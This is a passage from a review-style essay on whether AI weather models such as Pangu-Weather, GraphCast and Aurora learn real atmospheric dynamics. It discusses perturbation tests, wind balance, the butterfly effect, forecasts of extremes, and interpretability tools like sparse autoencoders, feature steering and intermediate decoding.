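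One reply is that agreement across many storms, variables and lead times narrows the alternatives. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with the mechanism would match a physical adjoint in 90% of storms and an interpolator would match it in 60%. If both were equally likely beforehand, one match makes the mechanism 1.5 times as likely as interpolation, and ten independent matches make it about 58 times as likely (1.5¹⁰). An interpolator that matched the adjoint for every variable and lead time would also have to reproduce so many of the relations in the equations that, for familiar weather, the difference between it and a model with the mechanism might hardly matter.

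But the matches are probably not independent. An interpolator with enough stored cases to match one ordinary Atlantic storm will probably match the next one too, so the hundredth match adds little evidence. A single test under unfamiliar conditions, where the two kinds of model should differ, can be stronger evidence than many more matches.

### Disturbing an atmosphere at rest

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, created such conditions for Pangu-Weather. The perturbation runs for Xynthia had altered a real storm, whereas Hakim and Masanam started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any state in the training data. Left alone, the model would change this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

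x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is one step of Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the average state and f is any forcing they chose to add. With no disturbance, the state stays at x̄. They then added a local disturbance, and its effects spread gradually in all four experiments. They had expected it to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented this.

One experiment lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 metres over the North Pacific and left the wind, temperature and all other levels unchanged, so the low lacked the winds that accompany real lows of this size. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the height contours, as it does around real lows. Meanwhile, the low filled from 100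 metres to 58. The Earth's rotation should turn the wind this way over roughly this time.

Pangu-Weather went through the unbalanced stages in the right order, even though separately trained networks make its one-, three- and six-hour forecasts. This is hard to explain as memorization, because a network that had learned only that winds follow height contours could have produced balanced winds in the first hour.

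In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. A strong one decayed when they set the humidity to zero. A sensitivity map for a weak system would not reveal the threshold, because it would describe only the effects of small changes around a storm that never develops.

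The dry run shows that the simulated hurricane needs water vapour, but it doesn't show that the network represents the heat released by condensation. Hakim and Masanam describe what the network learned as a conditional association between vapour and hurricane development. They tested the effect of heat separately by warming the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 kelvin per day. The winds near the heating formed the pattern that theory predicts, and a train of waves spread into the middle latitudes. By day 20, the 500-hectopascal surface there had risen or fallen by more than 100 metres in places. In the fourth experiment, a trough at the western end of the North Pacific storm track produced a surface cyclone to its east within two days, as real troughs do.

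These results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned some large-scale dynamics that hold outside its training data. The results are mostly qualitative, however. Hakim and Masanam compared them with theory and earlier studies but did not run the same experiments in a physical model. They also built the trough and the hurricane seeds from statistical patterns in real weather, so those disturbances resembled the training data more than the low without wind did.

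### Whether wind and pressure fit together

An attribution map explains one number from a forecast, so it can't show whether different parts of the forecast are consistent with each other. Balance tests check this. Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on large-scale winds. The wind for which they would cancel exactly is the geostrophic wind:

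V = (1/f) k × ∇Φ

where Φ is geopotential, f measures the effect of rotation at that latitude (not the forcing above) and k points upward. The remaining, ageostrophic wind is much weaker, but it makes air converge and rise, which leads to cloud and rain.

In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and ECMWF's physical model. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind was too low and fell further with lead time, while in the physical model it stayed close to ERA5's. Vertical motion, calculated from the horizontal winds, was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the model used to produce ERA5. Pangu-Weather's winds were therefore too close to geostrophic balance and lacked some of the motion that produces active weather. These averages covered only a few days in September 2023.

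Smoothing explains much of this, because ageostrophic winds occur mostly at small scales, which AI forecasts blur. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) repeated the comparison for three other models, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, using ERA5 data smoothed to match them, and found that all three had very similar balance to ERA5. The networks may therefore have learned the large-scale relation between wind and pressure, even if their forecasts lack detail. In a regional model's forecasts of storm Poly, by contrast, the ageostrophic winds were unrealistically strong, and smoothing the fields brought these winds closer to those of a physical model (*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, 2026).

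Tropical cyclones are a harder test because air circles the centre so tightly that the balance must also include the centrifugal effect. This is called gradient wind balance. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports on a study of roughly 200 storms from 2020 to 2025, all outside the training periods of the two models tested, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. Both models forecast the tracks well, but their winds departed notably from gradient wind balance near the storm centres, and the inner cores tended to be too large. Even so, the winds could look realistic on a map.

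Other features are more realistic. Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, found that four AI models reproduced the warm core of a tropical cyclone and the inflow near the surface, but always underestimated the strongest winds, which they trace mainly to the same bias in ERA5. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer ensemble models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use still had storm intensities close to ERA5's after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. But after correcting for differences in the overall range of winds and pressures, the researchers found the same relation between wind and pressure as in the operational analyses. This is consistent with the Rice result, because a storm can have the right peak wind for its central pressure and still have the wrong winds at other distances from the centre.

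ERA5 can't explain every case in which AI models forecast winds that are too weak. AI forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck Europe in November 2023, underestimated the strongest winds even compared with ERA5, according to *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023).

### The missing butterfly effect

In a physical model, very small disturbances grow much faster than large ones. They first grow in areas of thunderstorms and heavy rain, then spread and eventually change the weather over whole continents. Reducing errors in the starting state therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, which is the reason for the usual two-week limit on forecasts. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. A gradient can't reveal it, because halving a disturbance always halves the effect in a gradient-based estimate, so researchers have to run the model with disturbances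 of several sizes.

Selz and Craig first did this for Pangu-Weather in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) and found no such rapid growth. Their 2026 study tested six AI models against ICON, a German physical model. They started five forecasts on 26 June 2021 from states that differed by only 0.1% of typical analysis errors. In the most detailed version of ICON, the wind variance among the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Coarser versions behaved similarly, including one about as smooth as the AI models, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the AI results.

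In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, disturbances grew only slowly from the start. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and the hybrid NeuralGCM had some faster growth, but it came from numerical noise. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, the fast growth disappeared. The early differences were concentrated where it rained in ICON, but not in any of the AI models. After about two days, disturbances grew at similar rates in the AI and physical models.

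These results also bear on how far ahead forecasts could reach. By Selz and Craig's measure, ICON had a limit of 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no sign of a limit, so in these models an ever more accurate starting state would keep extending the forecast. Selz and Craig trust the physical models more on this question, and cite Vonich and Hakim's work on long forecasts as an alternative view. They see no evidence that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, because errors in today's analyses are too large for it to matter.

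Two explanations point to the training data. Selz and Craig note that analyses differ from the true atmosphere by far more than the disturbances they tested. A network trained on analyses therefore cannot learn the effect of such small disturbances, and should ideally make nearly the same forecast with and without them. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead blame the absence of fast, small-scale processes from the data. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When networks received all the variables at short intervals, they had a butterfly effect similar to the real one, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

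Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its 24-hour network makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour network on its own, small disturbances grew rapidly, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They don't claim that this rapid growth is the true butterfly effect, since the fastest growth was not always where it rained.

They also trained networks to estimate past weather from later conditions. Solving the physical equations backwards in time fails quickly because friction and mixing erase information the calculation needs. Yet a network trained on ERA5 estimated past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a forecasting network of the same design. One possible explanation is that networks learn how weather patterns follow one another, much as one might learn a video, which plays equally well in reverse. Hassanzadeh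 and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because the models reproduce real atmospheric behaviour in dynamical tests and because predicting backwards is still harder than forecasting. They think the networks learn a smoother version of the atmosphere that includes the average effect of small-scale processes but not the processes themselves.

The claim that a model has learned "the mechanism" is therefore too broad. The evidence is fairly good for large-scale steps, such as a trough producing a surface cyclone, but weaker for steps that involve thunderstorms, including much of the process by which humidity affects wind.

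Newer ensemble models fill some of these gaps. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble, using the same starting date as Selz and Craig. In all four, forecast differences moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The three purely learned models also had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but only the hybrid NeuralGCM reproduced the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large. Only NeuralGCM had small enough initial differences at scales around 400 kilometres to test for rapid growth there, and those differences did not grow rapidly.

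### Storms outside the record

The equation and the interpolator should differ most for storms stronger than any in training. Sun and others, cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, studied such "gray swans", plausible extremes with no precedent in the data. They found that AI models could not forecast these events when the training data contained nothing similar, but could learn from dynamically similar events in other regions. The second finding helps explain forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. A good interpolator would behave in much the same way, since it could apply examples from one region to another but could not forecast a storm stronger than any it had stored.

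The evidence on local records is different. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and others reported that physical models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) traces much of this result to the scoring. A model trained to forecast something close to the average outcome rarely forecasts a record. Scoring only the days on which a record occurred favours a model that forecasts records often, because its false alarms don't count. After separating out such biases, the paper finds that the physical and AI forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking levels.

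AI ensembles do better still. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every lead time tested. The AI ensembles missed fewer records, and weather station measurements confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

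This is strong evidence that AI models can forecast beyond a place's own history, but it doesn't rule out interpolation. A temperature of 40°C may be a record in one city and routine in another, and a network trained on both can use what it learned from the second city to forecast the record in the first. To tell extrapolation from interpolation, researchers need events without a close match anywhere in the training data.

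AI models can at least produce storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients to make small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American east coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Like Whittaker and Di Luca's intensified heatwave, this storm still needs testing in a physical model.

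### Does understanding require components?

O'Loughlin and colleagues would regard even a successful perturbation test as the wrong kind of evidence for how a model works. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: instrumental (knowing that a model performs well), statistical (knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs) and component-level (knowing which part of the model causes a given behaviour). Attribution and input changes can provide only statistical understanding. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that researchers should build models with parts they can understand, instead of adding explanations afterwards.

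One of their examples is an ancestor of SFNO, the network in the Xynthia comparison. The ancestor's forecasts became unstable before day ten. Its developers traced the fault to a component that represented weather patterns as waves on a flat, repeating surface, which doesn't work at the poles. They replaced these with waves suited to a sphere, and the new model stayed stable for up to a year. An attribution map might have shown odd influence near the poles, but it could not have identified the component responsible.

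O'Loughlin and colleagues also describe neural networks that emulate convection in a climate model. A network without physical constraints was the most accurate in the familiar climate, but a network with layers that enforce the conservation of energy and water did better in a climate 4 kelvins warmer. The unconstrained network's physical fault was not visible in its forecasts for familiar conditions, and the interpolator's would not be either.

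The best answer to them is that a claim about mechanism implies what should happen if someone changes an intermediate stage, and researchers can test this without identifying components. Hakim and Masanam did this by adding heat directly to the tropical air, bypassing condensation. Such tests can, in principle, check each link in the chain from humidity to wind, which a map of initial influences cannot.

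Components with a physical meaning don't guarantee the right behaviour either. NeuralGCM solves equations for the large-scale flow, yet it too lacks a realistic butterfly effect. Selz and Craig point out that its learned parts were trained together with the equations to match the same data as other AI models, and so act as corrections towards the same goal. In the convection example, a third network that had no conservation layers, but was penalised during training for breaking the conservation laws, also beat the unconstrained network in the warmer climate. O'Loughlin and colleagues themselves accept that the parts of a physical climate model interact in ways that are hard to separate, and that a reliable statistical relation can sometimes be more useful than knowing what one component does.

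Their approach still has one clear advantage, because a layer that enforces conservation of energy does so for every input, including weather nobody has thought to test, whereas a perturbation test covers only the disturbances that researchers tried. To learn as much about a network without such layers, researchers would have to find out what its internal features represent and what changing them does.

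## What the inside of the model adds

Attribution leaves out the steps between the inputs and the forecast, such as the two routes by which moisture strengthens the wind in the toy model. Anyone with access to the model's internal values can measure each route separately by running the forecast once with the actual moisture and once with none, then copying values from the dry run into the moist run. Copying the dry run's wind after one step (8 instead of 9.6) lowers the final wind by 1.28. Copying the dry run's remaining moisture instead lowers the final wind by 0.4.

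*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this technique, activation patching, as the basic tool for testing ideas about a network's internal steps. It also lists the risks that a copied value may not fit the other values in the network and that another part of the network may do the same job.

Patching is easy in the toy model because the intermediate state consists of wind and moisture. GraphCast's encoder turns the weather into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh. Sixteen layers update these hidden numbers in turn, and a decoder converts the result back into weather. None of the 512 numbers has a name or a unit, so researchers have to find out what they represent and then change them to see whether the forecast depends on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) describes the goal as finding features (meaningful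 patterns in the hidden numbers) and the circuits that connect them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that recovers a known quantity from the model's hidden numbers. It can only find quantities that researchers think to look for. *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora’s Encoder* (2026) reports that Aurora's encoder separates land from sea well, except along coasts, but that probes missed more of the rarest heat extremes than of more common ones.

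### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. Single hidden numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things, so the method searches for combinations of them. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied it to GraphCast. Their main version approximates the 512 numbers at a mesh point, v, as

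v ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆ + b

Each d is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, called a feature, and its α is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. The offset b is the same everywhere. At most 32 of the 4,096 activations can be nonzero at any point. Training adjusts the patterns until these short sums reproduce the hidden numbers as closely as possible. MacMillan and Ouellette used 2.39 billion examples from GraphCast's eighth layer, collected from forecasts that started every six hours from 1979 to 2019.

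Researchers then compared the features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of storm points that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best single hidden number scored 0.01. The feature was active in every major cyclone basin and followed individual storms. For atmospheric rivers, a single hidden number scored 0.30, close to the features' scores. For blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts passing storms, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may still represent blocking in a form that this tool can't isolate.

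Many features follow daily or yearly cycles. One is active over dry land in the early morning, and another over rainforests during the day. A cycle alone is no sign of learning, though, because the input data also contain cycles. MacMillan and Ouellette found daily and seasonal cycles even when they repeated the procedure on a GraphCast with random weights. The random network's features mostly marked fixed regions, whereas the trained network's looked much more like weather.

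### Sea ice and the model's own grid

Two seasonal features track the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast receives no sea-ice data, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the atmosphere. Attribution to inputs could not have found these features. But the evidence is only a correlation. Ice follows the seasons closely, and GraphCast receives the time of year, so a feature for "cold polar sea in winter" would track the ice almost as well. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice would help to separate the two explanations.

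Other features are active mainly in patterns that match the structure of GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. GraphCast's developers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and points from the early rounds have long-distance connections that later points lack. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features grid-locked and consider them undesirable for interpretation, but leave open whether the features harm the forecasts.

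### Strengthening a hurricane from inside

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts by multiplying its activation by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Higher factors produced a stronger hurricane and lower factors a weaker one. The highest factor led to a runaway, unphysical storm, but with the others Ida kept roughly the same path and weakened over land.

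The altered storms also passed several physical checks. The change in pressure with height was still largely consistent with the temperature, and the air flow approximately conserved mass. At moderate scaling factors, the winds around the eye matched the pressure differences, so changing one feature had changed wind and pressure together in the right proportion.

This could mean that the feature represents a whole hurricane, not just strong rotation. It could also mean that later layers repair whatever they receive, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette leave for future research. Either way, the experiment doesn't show how GraphCast develops a hurricane from humid air, because it intervenes at a point where the model already represents the storm.

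### Features depend on the tool

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer, each with different random starting values, and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Every autoencoder had a feature that matched the storms' positions, but the best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. In some autoencoders the best feature scored far higher than the second-best, and in others only slightly higher.

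The overall arrangement was more stable than the individual features. Several features shared the information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern, and a smaller group reflected both position and pressure pattern. Liu and colleagues did not alter the features, so they note that this establishes "correspondence rather than use".

The features found also depend on the type of autoencoder. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, compared two types on another weather model, SONNY. The standard type had 566 working features, while a version that let each feature respond along its own curve had 975. Both had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut's centre. Only the new version had one centred on the western European heatwave of June 2019, and the standard version's closest match was 51 degrees away. A feature missing from one autoencoder's list may therefore still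 be present in the weather model.

### The audit of GraphCast's features

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether a feature needs a physical meaning to affect the forecast. Using MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, they first identified grid-locked features by shifting the whole atmosphere east or west by five different angles. A feature that represents weather should move with the atmosphere, but six features stayed at the same mesh points after every shift.

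They then set individual features to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020. Removing one grid-locked feature raised the global error in 500-hectopascal height by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a land-marking feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects.

GraphCast's accuracy therefore depends partly on features with no meteorological meaning. Gu and Last suggest that these features might help carry information between regions, but a preliminary test did not support this. Some of the added error may come from the way the features were removed. A grid-locked feature is always active at the same points, so setting it to zero gives the later layers a state that never occurred in training. Replacing its activation with the average at each point would be a less disruptive test.

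The second part of the audit concerns features with physical labels. Gu and Last measured which weather variable was most unusual where each feature was active. To rule out chance matches, they repeated the comparison with the weather rotated to 127 other positions, and they kept a label only if one variable clearly stood out. They labelled a feature associated with strongly rising air "convection" and one associated with rotating winds in the lower atmosphere "low-level vorticity".

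GraphCast tends to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak, and Gu and Last tried to correct this in seven storms. At every step of a four-day forecast, they changed one feature within 1,500 kilometres of the storm's starting position:

f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

Here f is the feature's activation and f_normal is its usual value at that place and time of year when there is no storm. Setting α = 0 removes the storm's excess activation, and setting α = 2 doubles it.

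Removing the excess reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for convection and 3.0 for vorticity. Doing the same to control features, which are active about as often worldwide, had an effect of less than 0.1 hectopascals. This control is weak because those features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as the convection features, so there was little to remove. Gu and Last also designed a stronger control, an equally large change in a random direction, but ran it only for a group of three convection features.

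Amplifying the features brought the storms' forecast central pressure closer to ERA5. With the best value of α for each storm, the error fell by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. A forecaster could not know that value in advance, so Gu and Last also chose α for each storm from the results for the other six. They compared the results with an ordinary bias correction, which adjusts the forecast pressure by the average error in the other six storms.

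| Forecast | Median pressure error, best α for each storm | Median pressure error, α chosen from other storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.4–6.5 hPa | 6.4–6.5 hPa |
| Convection amplified | 2.4 hPa | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity amplified | 2.5 hPa | 2.5 hPa |
| Bias correction | does not apply | 2.3 hPa |

The gain from convection disappears because the storms need different values of α. With α = 2.5, the error fell by 71% for Ida but more than quadrupled for Typhoon Haiyan. The gain from vorticity remains, but it is no larger than the gain from the bias correction. In five Southern Hemisphere storms, doubling a group of three convection features reduced the error in four and increased it in one.

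Amplifying a feature changes the whole forecast storm, not just the reported pressure, as bias correction does. But a forecast that matches ERA5 more closely may not match the real storm more closely, because ERA5's lowest pressures for the original seven storms were more than 40 hectopascals too high.

Gu and Last stress that their labels are statistical associations. Altering a feature with a physical label may improve a forecast even if the feature does not act as the process it is named after. In a cyclone, rising air, rotation and moisture occur together, so a "convection" feature might represent the storm's strength in general. Any change that made GraphCast represent a stronger storm could then lower the forecast pressure. Doubling either group of features in Ida did raise the activation of the cyclone feature, by up to 65%.

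A better test of the label would check whether the effects of convection appear in the right order. Amplifying the feature should first increase the rising motion and rain, then warm the air above, and only then lower the pressure and strengthen the winds. Amplifying it in dry air should have little effect.

### Watching the forecast form, layer by layer

Intermediate decoding shows how a forecast develops through a model's layers. The method takes the hidden numbers after a given layer, skips the remaining layers and passes the numbers to the model's own decoder, which turns them into weather maps. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* applies this method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather.

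The decoder expects the format of the final layer, however, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different arrangement. Direct decoding therefore gives poor maps, with artefacts and impossible values. To correct for this, the researchers trained a translator for each layer:

x̂ᵢ = decoder(Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state after layer i. The matrix Wᵢ rearranges and rescales its numbers, and bᵢ shifts them. Training on forecasts from 2020 brings the result as close as possible to the final hidden state. Each translator applies the same formula everywhere on the globe. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution between some layers, so they sometimes need two or three translators in a row.

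Much of the forecast exists before the first of these layers. With only the encoder and decoder, GraphCast's error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming no change. Its predicted change in 500-hectopascal height had a correlation of 0.82 with the full forecast's, compared with 0.61 in the other two models. The mesh points have not exchanged any information at that stage, so the two input states and the differences between neighbouring grid points seem to be enough to move large waves along.

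Nearly every later layer reduces the error further. In GraphCast, the first layers change the 500-hectopascal height by up to about 30 metres over broad areas, while late layers make finer changes of up to about 4 metres. Pressure patterns improve in the early layers, and humidity improves mostly in the last ones. Large-scale winds and pressure are close to balance from the start in GraphCast and Aurora, and smaller scales approach balance gradually in all three models.

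The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. In GraphCast's early layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's position was closer to the current position than to the one six hours later. From the eighth layer on, it was closer to the later position.

These maps show the model's intermediate results only indirectly. Each translator is trained to predict the final hidden state, so it may do a little of the forecasting itself, although using a single linear formula for the whole globe limits how much it can do. The maps also leave out any information that such a formula can't extract. A map decoded from layer 4 shows that the information is present in that layer, but it doesn't show whether layer 5 uses it.

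### Do the models simulate particles?

Given their similarities, the models may have learned the same description of the atmosphere. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI models may be solving physical equations, though different ones from those in physical models.

Their argument starts from the way each layer adds a change to the hidden numbers. If a network had very many layers, each making a tiny change, its calculation would become a differential equation:

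dXₙ/ds = v(X₁, …, X_N, s)

Xₙ is the list of hidden numbers at mesh point n, N is the number of mesh points, s is the depth in the network and v is the learned rule for how Xₙ changes. GraphCast has 512 hidden numbers per point, so Xₙ can be treated as the position of a particle in a 512-dimensional space, where the other particles influence its motion. Each mesh point stays over the same place on Earth while its hidden numbers change, so the particles are not parcels of air. A pass through all of GraphCast's layers produces one six-hour step, so depth isn't time either.

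Craig and colleagues then hypothesise that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned quantity, which they call a free energy by analogy with thermodynamics. This kind of motion, called a gradient flow, should slow near the minimum. They expect the largest changes, which come first, to affect the largest weather patterns. The hypothesis assumes that training favours a direct path from the first hidden state to the last, and they mark this step as "not rigorous" in their workshop slides.

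One piece of evidence is that AI models' forecast errors correlate more strongly with each other than with those of physical models. Another is a score that measures how closely two models agree on which weather situations are similar. In preliminary results for January 2020, different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 against each other. GraphCast and Aurora scored from about 0.5 in the wintry middle latitudes to about 0.8 in the tropics. Craig and colleagues also found that GraphCast and Aurora change large scales before small ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

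This evidence also fits simpler explanations. GraphCast and Aurora both learned from ERA5 to do much the same task, so they would probably treat similar weather as similar whatever rule they followed. Comparing each model's hidden states with the raw weather data would show how much of the agreement comes from the weather itself. The order of scales could arise because most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so a network trained to reduce squared error gains most by correcting those first.

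The particle description could fit any network whose layers add changes in this way. The free energy is more testable, but researchers would need to find a formula for it and show that it falls from layer to layer in new forecasts. Craig and colleagues leave open how the free energy depends on the hidden numbers.

### How internal methods and attribution can check each other

The methods provide different kinds of evidence:

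| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which inputs influence the forecast | The steps in between |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which patterns recur in the hidden numbers | Whether the model uses them |
| Altering a feature | That the forecast responds to the feature | Whether the feature's label is right |
| Intermediate decoding | What forecast a translator can recover at each layer | How the layers produce it |

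In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) applied both approaches to a small version of Aurora. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the model's hidden state over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the inputs. The inputs with the highest relevance scores were around the storm's centre and fronts. Masking the top 1% of inputs changed the pressure forecast 3.3 times as much as masking a random 1%.

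A storm-shaped attribution map is not enough to establish that Aurora has a distinct internal representation of storms. In a separate analysis of the model's hidden states over the United States, the states differed mainly by season, and 17 stormy days did not form a group apart from 30 calm ones. The analysis could have missed such a representation, because it covered few days and used a method that finds only linear patterns.

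Attribution can also help test a feature's label. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a cyclone feature might only detect strong rotation. The gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the inputs would show whether the feature also responds to temperature, pressure and humidity, though correlated inputs would make the result harder to interpret.

Gu and Last's rotation test could show which parts of an attribution map come from the mesh. If the weather is moved 90 degrees east, the map should mostly move with it. Spots that stay in place would suggest an effect of the mesh, or of land and mountains, which don't move. Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast's response to a small disturbance stayed stuck at one grid point, and intermediate decoding might help explain why. Researchers could decode forecasts with and without the disturbance and look for the layer that should have moved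 the response away. However, the translators used for decoding were trained on ordinary weather and might not work on such an artificial disturbance.

Combining the methods could also test a link in the chain from humidity to wind. A researcher would raise the humidity where attribution gives it a high score and record how much the wind strengthens. They would then repeat the run with the same extra humidity but hold the convection feature at its original activation. The part of the response that disappears depends on the feature, just as patching separated the 1.28 from the 0.4 in the toy model. The version of relevance propagation that Pruschke and Potthast are developing for AICON could also show the route across the mesh.

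If the wind strengthened just as much with the feature held fixed, humidity might act through other features, or another part of the network might have compensated for the fixed feature. Holding several related features fixed at once would help tell these cases apart.
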